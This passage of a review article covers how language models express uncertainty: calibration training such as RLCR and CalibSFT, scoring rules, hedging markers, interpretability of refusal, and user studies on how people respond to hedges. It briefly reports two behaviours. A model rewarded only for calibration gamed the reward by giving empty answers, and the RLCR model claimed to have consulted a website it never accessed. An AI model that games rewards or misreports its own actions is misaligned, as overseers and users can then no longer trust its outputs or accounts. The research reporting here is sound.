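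How much a model hedged was only loosely related to its semantic entropy, the spread of its sampled answers over different meanings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on PopQA. Some of this mismatch is harmless. A model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt, but its entropy is zero. The mismatch is dangerous when a model's answer changes from run to run but sounds certain every time.

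Ji and colleagues tested whether this mismatch helps predict hallucinations. They gave a simple classifier both scores, the semantic entropy and the amount of hedging, and compared it with classifiers that had only one. The table shows the AUROC on two of the three question sets and how often each model declined to answer.

| Model and questions | Declined to answer | Semantic entropy | Hedging | Both |
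|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 5.4% | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 1.9% | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 3.5% | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 42.8% | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 15.4% | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 37.1% | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

Using both scores together did better than using semantic entropy alone in every case, including on Natural Questions. The gain was small on TriviaQA but large on PopQA, where the models declined to answer far more often. Ji and colleagues counted a refusal as "not a hallucination", and a refusal is also the strongest expression of doubt. Much of the hedging score's success may therefore come from detecting replies that contain no answer, which any reader could spot. A test restricted to actual answers would show whether the mismatch itself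 is a warning sign.

The team also used the direction to make the model's stated confidence match how much its sampled answers agreed. When a question had high semantic entropy but the model was likely to sound certain, the software steered it towards doubt, and steered harder the larger the mismatch. Confident false answers became about 30% less common on average. In Llama 3.1 8B they fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all replies, while refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Only 3.4% of replies were false answers with a clear hedge, so the method mostly made the model decline to answer and only occasionally made it write "I think".

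Some of the improvement did not depend on finding the right direction. On TriviaQA, steering Llama in a random direction reduced confident false answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the hedging direction reduced them to 19.0%. The difference was much larger on Natural Questions, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with a random direction and to 26.2% with the hedging direction.

### The familiar name that switches off "I don't know"

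A model can hedge or give a percentage only if it answers at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline. The researchers traced how the model's features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts, influence one another. They found that the model declines by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active for any question and leads it to reply that it has too little information. When the question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this group and the model answers.

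Nothing suppressed the default for the invented-sounding name Michael Batkin, so the model declined to name his sport. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. Weakening the "can't answer" features had the same effect. These interventions are good evidence that the features cause the choice rather than merely accompany it.

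The same thing can happen without any interference if the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name suppresses "I don't know", and the model produces a plausible answer instead. This explains one way a confident error can arise, but not how often it happens. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the findings may be artefacts of the tools.

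The feature also responds to the person rather than the particular fact. If a model's training data included the architect's name in many lists of buildings, the model could treat the name as familiar and answer "1958", even if none of those lists gave a year of birth.

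## Training with rewards for accurate confidence: RLCR

If a model's activations contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states, training might teach it to state that estimate. But the usual training for reasoning models tends to make them more overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward in that training so that a model earns more when its stated confidence is accurate.

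### A reward of 1 or 0

Reinforcement learning usually gives reasoning models a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Suppose 1961 has a 60% chance of being the architect's birth year. Answering "1961" then earns 0.6 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even answering "1958", which has a 10% chance of being right, earns 0.1 on average, so the reward encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so "1961, and I am 100% sure" earns as much as "perhaps 1961".

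### A reward that includes the confidence

The new method is called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.6, a right answer gets a reward of 0.84 and a wrong one gets −0.36. At a confidence of 0.95, a right answer gets almost 1, but a wrong one gets −0.90.

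If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model can't change p once it has chosen an answer, so it gets the highest average reward by stating q = p, which makes the last term zero. The average reward is then p². For 1961, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.24 if it states 95%.

The model still earns more for answers that are more likely to be correct, because p² rises with p. With accurate confidence, 1961 earns 0.36, 1964 earns 0.09, and an absurd year with zero confidence earns 0. SaySelf's reward doesn't favor likelier answers in this way because it measures only calibration. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for calibration alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

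### Why a logarithmic penalty can favour wrong answers

The squared gap is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The logarithmic score is another. In RLCR it would give a right answer 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). The best confidence is still q = p, but the average reward becomes

p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward, squared penalty | Average reward, logarithmic penalty |
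|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, the reward falls as p rises from 0 to about 0.27, and it stays negative until p reaches about 0.65. A model with a 60% chance of being right about 1961 would therefore earn more by answering "3050" with zero confidence. A larger bonus for right answers would shrink this range but never eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The squared gap can't exceed 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough to prevent the problem.

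Damani and colleagues showed the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the squared penalty, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it almost always gave the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but got no answers right.

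The prompt in this game offered −1 as a fallback answer, which made the trick easy to find. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse and was only slightly worse than the squared one, with an accuracy of 59.5% against 62.1%. The incentive to give wrong answers still exists, but a model may never discover it.

The logarithmic score is also safe if the model can't choose which claim it is scored on. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to estimate the probability of news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. The question fixes the event, so the model can't pick an easy wrong answer. On 965 new questions, training with the logarithmic score cut the ECE from 0.110 to 0.043, the lowest of five proper scoring rules. The squared penalty reached 0.057 but had the best AUROC, at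 0.751. A rule that mostly responds to changes near 50% left the ECE at 0.095. In theory all five rules favour the same forecasts, so the differences must come from how training proceeds, although the main comparison has only one training run per rule.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so the right answer was often uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

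The paper mainly compares RLCR with training the same model on the 1-or-0 reward. It also tries replacing the stated confidence of the model trained on the 1-or-0 reward with either the average token probability of the answer or the output of a second 7B model trained to judge whether the answer was right.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
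| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 1-or-0 reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1-or-0 reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 1-or-0 reward, second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR achieved a much lower ECE than the 1-or-0 reward with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the 1-or-0 model is a weak baseline for calibration, because it was never trained to state a confidence and its answers nearly always expressed near-certainty. The second model is a stronger baseline, which came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but separated right from wrong answers less well on the other sets. It also requires running two models.

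The average ECE of 0.21 on the other sets includes errors in both directions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.34, which must come mostly from overconfidence. On common-sense questions it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30, which must come mostly from underconfidence. This is the hard-easy effect again. RLCR seems to have taught the model a level of confidence that suits HotpotQA, and the model adjusts it too little on other sets.

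The model's confidence in competing answers also became less consistent on unfamiliar questions. If only one year can be right, the confidence figures for 1961, 1964 and 1958 should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%. On other datasets they often exceeded 100%, though by less than with the 1-or-0 reward.

RLCR had less of an advantage in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, its ECE was 0.10, the same as the second model's, but its AUROC was lower (0.67 against 0.78). It caught up after warm-up training on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, but the warm-up lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding an instruction to the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

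The method also worked on other models, to varying degrees. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.38 with the 1-or-0 reward and 0.09 with RLCR. Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.36 with the 1-or-0 reward and 0.23 with RLCR, and its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58.

### Whether the written analysis helps

RLCR changes both the reward and the format of the response, so Damani and colleagues tested each model with and without the analysis of what could be wrong.

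| Reward used in training | Analysis written | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 1 or 0 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 1 or 0 | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, and the analysis adds a little more. The small gain from the analysis for RLCR may be an overestimate, because that model always wrote an analysis in training and was then tested without one. A model trained without the analysis might adapt. Omitting the analysis also shortened responses on HotpotQA by more than half.

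The researchers also tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They removed the confidence figures from RLCR responses and trained classifiers to predict from the remaining text whether the answer was right. Small classifiers did better with these texts than with responses from the 1-or-0 model, which contain no analysis. A 7B classifier did equally well with both, presumably because it could find the weak points in a solution without the analysis.

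The reasons in the analysis can be wrong even when the confidence is sensible. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name with 25% confidence, while the 1-or-0 model gave another wrong name with 100% confidence. In its analysis, the RLCR model wrote that the name was not well known in the field, which is a fair reason for doubt. But it also wrote that the awarding society's website didn't list the winner, although it had not accessed any website.

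In one mathematics problem, five friends had watched some films together and others in smaller groups, and the question was how many different films they had seen. The model answered 71 instead of 63 because it did not subtract the films that the smaller groups had shared. Its analysis did not identify this error and instead flagged an ambiguous phrase in the question. The stated confidence of 60% would have given a user reason to check the answer, but the analysis would have directed them to the wrong step. The reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so it does not favour a true explanation over a false one.

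### A score at the end or a marker along the way

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a confidence score given at the end with a marker, the word "uncertain" in brackets, that a model can write at any point in its reasoning. The score comes too late to change the answer, but software that detects the marker can search for missing information before the model gives its answer.

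They scored Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward in another form. The ECE on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy was almost unchanged. The share of wrong answers in which the model stated more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% afterwards.

The marker has its own reward:

| | No marker | Marker |
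|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Assuming that writing the marker doesn't affect the answer, including it gives a higher average reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The answer 1961, at 60%, is just above that level, so the model would leave the marker out. To get warnings at a different level of doubt, a developer would have to change the rewards and retrain the model, whereas with a score they could just change the threshold.

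Across six question sets, wrong replies without a marker fell from 44% of all replies to 13%. After training, replies with the marker were right about 15% of the time and replies without it about 59%. The marker is therefore a useful warning, but replies without it are still often wrong. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%. Part of that gain probably comes from the model learning the required format, since the untrained model gave a correctly formatted final answer only 59% of the time.

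Guo and colleagues then used each signal to decide when to search for evidence. With the score, the model searched on 48% of questions and answered 41.6% correctly. With the marker, it searched on 61% and answered 40.9% correctly. A system that searched every time answered 28.4% correctly. This difference doesn't prove that the signals were good guides to when to search, because the researchers do not report how the trained models would do if they searched every time, and the training may have improved their answers in other ways.

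Using the score thus gave slightly better results with fewer searches. The marker may be more useful in long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it, but the experiments covered only factual questions.

### Starting from a few high numbers

The derivation of RLCR's reward shows which confidence is best, but a model can learn to state that confidence only if it sometimes tries it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before this kind of training, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses.

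Reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to the responses it samples. If the model states the confidence value cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the push towards that value is

push = πᵢ × (average reward for cᵢ − average reward over all values)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 98 responses out of 100 and 30% in the other two. Stating 30% gets a much higher reward on average, but the training push towards it is only 0.008. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong. Training therefore does little to correct a model that almost always answers "95%".

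When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not rise. The model seemed to bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy by shifting between a few confidence values it used often, without learning which answers were more likely to be wrong. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

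Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 or 0). If 60% of the responses are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the average target is still 0.6. The training data contain equal numbers of responses at each target. Without this balancing, 61% of the targets would be 0 or 1, and the model might learn to use only those extremes, as Cacioli's rescued Gemma model did. The model learns the reasoning from only the correct responses, but the confidence from all of them.

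The table shows averages over eight sets of mathematics problems, the subject of the training, and eight sets of other questions.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| 1-or-0 reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
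| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT improved both measures for RLCR and four other reinforcement-learning methods without lowering average accuracy. The narrow starting range limits what the model learns about its errors, but the problem looks less severe than the training curves suggest, because RLCR alone still raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824.

### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

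A single confidence figure doesn't suit a biography with a dozen claims. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring such a text by the forecasts a reader makes from it. A text is linguistically calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same subject, and a stronger model combined them into one, with expressions of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write in this style. Reinforcement learning then improved the content:

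1. The model writes a paragraph about the architect, without seeing the question that will follow.
2. A simulated reader gets the question "When was the architect born?" and lists every answer the paragraph suggests, with a probability for each.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

If the paragraph gives 1961 a 60% chance and 1964 a 30% chance, the reward is ln 0.6 = −0.51 when 1961 is right and ln 0.3 = −1.20 when 1964 is right. A paragraph that mentions only 1961, without a hedge, earns 0 if 1961 is right but, in theory, an unlimited penalty if it is wrong. The logarithm causes a problem in RLCR that it doesn't cause here, because here the reader must give the correct answer a high probability, and ruling out an obviously wrong year earns nothing.

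On trivia questions, both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained for factual accuracy, and the forecasts were at least about as accurate. The same was true for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. However, the calibration measure counts only the answer a reader considers most likely, so it doesn't show whether the model names the right alternatives.

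The model's stated confidence was also calibrated in biographies, which it had not been trained to write. It was more accurate there than the model trained for facts, partly because it made vaguer claims, which are more often true. In a paragraph on the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, who is South African, it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". This would rightly lead a reader to doubt both places but would not give them the correct one, which shows the limits of a small model.

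*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also trains a model on a listener's reaction, but the listener only accepts or rejects the answer. The software removes the answer itself from the text so that the listener judges the wording. Training ranks accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones equally best, rejected right answers next, and accepted wrong answers last. In a test on 100 trivia questions, the method led human listeners to accept 47% fewer wrong answers without accepting significantly fewer right ones.

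The trained models hedged more when they were likely to be wrong and said "I don't know" more often. When they were likely to be right, they used an authoritative tone and added details. On average, their tone therefore indicates how likely an answer is to be right, but it could also make the remaining confident errors more persuasive. Models without this training already invented supporting details, such as a memory of seeing a film at the cinema.

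Training on one listener also assumes that others will understand the text the same way. Yeh and colleagues address this by treating the confidence in a hedge as a range of probabilities that different readers might take from it, instead of a single number.

*LoVeC* (2025) avoids the question of interpretation by training a model with reinforcement learning to attach a numerical score to each sentence of a long text. The score should match an independent check of the sentence's facts. Unlike RLCR, the method doesn't penalize a false statement if the model gives it a low score. A biography could then keep a false sentence such as "He was born in 1958", with a score near zero beside it.

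## What users do with expressed uncertainty: the "I'm not sure, but..." experiment

Training can make a model's warnings more accurate, but a warning helps only if people respond to it sensibly. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how 404 participants responded to hedges.

### Less trust and better-placed trust

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. How much people should rely on advice depends on how accurate it is. A hedge that makes people doubt every answer reduces their reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones.

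Suppose a system gets half of a set of yes-or-no questions right, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If people agree with a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = ½ × a + ½ × (1 − b) = ½ + ½ × (a − b)

When half of a system's answers are right, someone who agrees with 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones gets 60% of the questions right. If hedges lower both rates by 20 points, they trust the system less but still get 60% right. Accuracy improves only if the gap between the two rates grows, which is what better-placed trust means here.

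### Medical questions and an invented search engine

Kim and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and preregistered their main analyses. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could use any source. Most also saw answers, with links, from "AI system A", an invented search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

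The participants were in four groups:

- No hedge (104 people): every answer began with "Yes" or "No".
- First-person hedge (92 people): half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".
- Impersonal hedge (94 people): half the answers began with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".
- No AI (114 people): participants saw no answers and did not hear about the system.

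The hedges appeared at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants would have gained nothing just by rejecting the hedged answers, so any improvement had to come from their own thinking or checking. The design isolates the effect of the wording, but it can't show how well people use hedges that appear on answers more likely to be wrong.

The table gives estimates that allow for differences between participants and between questions.

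| | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the system's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Said they searched the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
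| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with no hedge, the first-person hedge significantly lowered participants' agreement with the system and confidence in it, and raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects in the same direction, but none was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two hedges did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, and differed clearly only in how much people wanted to use the system.

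Participants in every group were about equally confident in their own answers, even though those who saw no hedges were right less often than those who saw first-person hedges.

### When people checked

The three groups with AI answers did not differ significantly in time spent or sources used, but participants treated hedged and unhedged answers differently. In the first-person group, they said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, they spent 2.23 minutes on a hedged answer and 1.84 on an unhedged one. Hedges therefore seem to make people put more effort into the hedged answers, which would be valuable if those were the answers that most needed checking.

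Participants' own reports of checking answers should be read with caution. They said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One wrote that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title matched it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave an answer little support.

### The overreliance that remained

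When the system was wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges answered only 33.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. When it was right, they answered 88.5% correctly, compared with 77.9% without AI, a gain about a third the size of the loss from wrong answers.

Hedging improved participants' accuracy on the questions the system got wrong, without lowering it on the ones it got right. Participants trusted the system less, and by this comparison their trust was also better placed. Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. The table shows how often participants were correct.

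| | First-person group, no hedge | First-person group, hedge | Impersonal group, no hedge | Impersonal group, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 92.2% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| System wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answers that carried it, both where it helped people and where it hurt them. But when a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in the impersonal and no-hedge groups. People may have taken "I'm not sure" as a reason to be more watchful of the whole system, and "it's not clear" as a reason to doubt only the answer to that question.

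The participants' own explanations fit this reading. When asked why the system hedged, 20.7% of the first-person group and 7.4% of the impersonal group mentioned its limitations. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. These analyses were exploratory and the groups were fairly small, so this reading is a hypothesis that needs to be tested in another experiment.

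Participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers even when those answers began with a first-person hedge. People without AI gave the wrong answer to the same questions only about 35% of the time.

The low accuracy of the system also favoured hedging. In the first-person group, a hedge cost 3.0 points of accuracy when the system was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If s is the share of answers the system gets right, random hedges help overall only if

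8.4 × (1 − s) > 3.0 × s, so s < 0.74

For the impersonal hedge, the limit is 0.57. These limits are rough, because people might behave differently with a more accurate system. But a system that is right 95% of the time would probably do harm by hedging at random, because most of its hedges would be attached to correct answers.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied hedges that do carry information. In their main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

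The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities that the participants could not see. The calibration gap is the difference between what people believe about the answers and the model's own confidence in them, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones. In numbers:

calibration gap = ECE of people's estimates − ECE of the model's confidence

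discrimination gap = AUROC of the model's confidence − AUROC of people's estimates

With GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations, the ECE was 0.264 for people's estimates and 0.104 for the model's confidence, a calibration gap of 0.160. The AUROC was 0.589 for people and 0.751 for the model, a discrimination gap of 0.162. The table also shows the gaps when the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model | Calibration gap, ordinary wording | Calibration gap, matched wording | Discrimination gap, ordinary wording | Discrimination gap, matched wording |
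|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.160 | 0.046 | 0.162 | 0.057 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.137 | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.024 | −0.030 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence about equally, which made the models less accurate than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right but 85% of a larger sample. Participants could not have known this, so some of their overestimates may have been reasonable. The discrimination gap is stronger evidence of a problem, since overestimating every answer's accuracy equally would not affect the AUROC.

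The researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence in the answers closely followed this wording. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a line such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

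Because no participant saw only matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues simulated that condition by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to a confidence of 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. They chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the improvement. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, people's AUROC for GPT-3.5 was still 0.649, up from 0.589 with ordinary explanations, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on that choice.

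On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers, 82% of which agreed with the model's. Matched wording helped them recognize which of the model's answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. Knowing when to trust the model improves a decision only if the person has a better source to turn to, and few participants knew enough about the subject to find a better answer. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants could look things up.

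### Doubt about a word, a reasoning step or the whole answer

A long answer can be reliable in one part and doubtful in another, so a more detailed display of uncertainty might help people decide what to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and the same kind of medical questions. Again, half of the AI's answers were right. A control group saw no uncertainty, and the other three groups saw one of these displays:

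- Words: red shading, darker for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.
- Reasoning relations: a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- Whole answer: a bar showing one percentage that the model had stated.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
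|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Reasoning relations | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

Shading the doubtful words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people trusted the AI more without getting better at telling which answers were right. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassures people about the rest of the text. That reassurance could be misleading, because a false statement can consist entirely of probable words.

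The diagram made participants check answers less often. They clicked a link for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% in the control group, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. CLUE's explanations also led people to open fewer sources.

People with the diagram searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of answers) than when it was right (15.7%), while the control group showed no significant difference. This more selective searching did not make the diagram group's final answers more accurate. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain, because a separate analysis in the paper gives much lower click rates for the diagram group.

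The single percentage lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed or checked. None of the displays significantly affected accuracy.

These results don't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and in the method behind the numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail requires its own method. They didn't calibrate the percentages, and better estimates might have helped more. The participants, most of whom had degrees, were sceptical from the start. Many in the control group checked answers because they already knew that AI makes mistakes.

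### What "very likely" means to people and to models

A reader can use a hedge well only if it means roughly what the reader thinks it means. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier psychological studies into a table of 115 phrases and the average probability people attach to each. They had GPT-4o use such phrases in its answers to science questions and calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right.

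| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "Very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "Sure" | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| "Likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The fitted values describe how reliable GPT-4o's answers were when they contained a phrase, not how the model understands the phrase. On these questions, a reader who trusted "very likely" more than "I think" would have had the order backwards. But some of the values look unreliable. A value of 0 for "likely" is implausible as a general rule, and "very likely" has exactly the same value as "can" and "reasonable to assume", which may mean there were too few examples to tell them apart.

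Models' readings of uncertainty expressions are much closer to people's when someone asks for them directly. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions. The models' averages followed the same order as people's and were mostly close to them, though somewhat higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

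The two studies are compatible, because a model can give the usual meaning of "very likely" when asked and still attach the phrase to answers that are right much less often than it implies. Teaching models what the words mean would therefore not solve the problem.

People also differ in how they read hedges. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked online workers to rate, from 0 to 100, the confidence expressed in 10,000 hedged sentences written by four models. They kept only the 12,762 of 50,000 ratings that were close to the average careful workers gave for each level of confidence. Carelessness probably explains many of the discarded ratings, but the filter would also have removed honest disagreement.

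For the 1,622 sentences that still had enough ratings, GPT-5's estimates were typically off from the human average by about 14 points, compared with about 7 for a small model trained on human ratings. Software can therefore learn how an average reader will interpret a hedge, but some users will read it as much stronger or weaker.

### Plain statements sound confident

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people respond when a model doesn't hedge. They showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to questions about capital cities, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on about 90% of answers that began with an expression of certainty and about 10% of those that began with an expression of doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain statements, so they took the absence of a hedge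 as a sign of confidence.

In a second test, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. When confident wording always marked right answers and hedges always marked wrong ones, people made the best choice 97% of the time. In two other groups, the wording was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and reliable afterwards.

| Misleading wording | Good decisions while some wording was misleading | Good decisions afterwards |
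|---|---|---|
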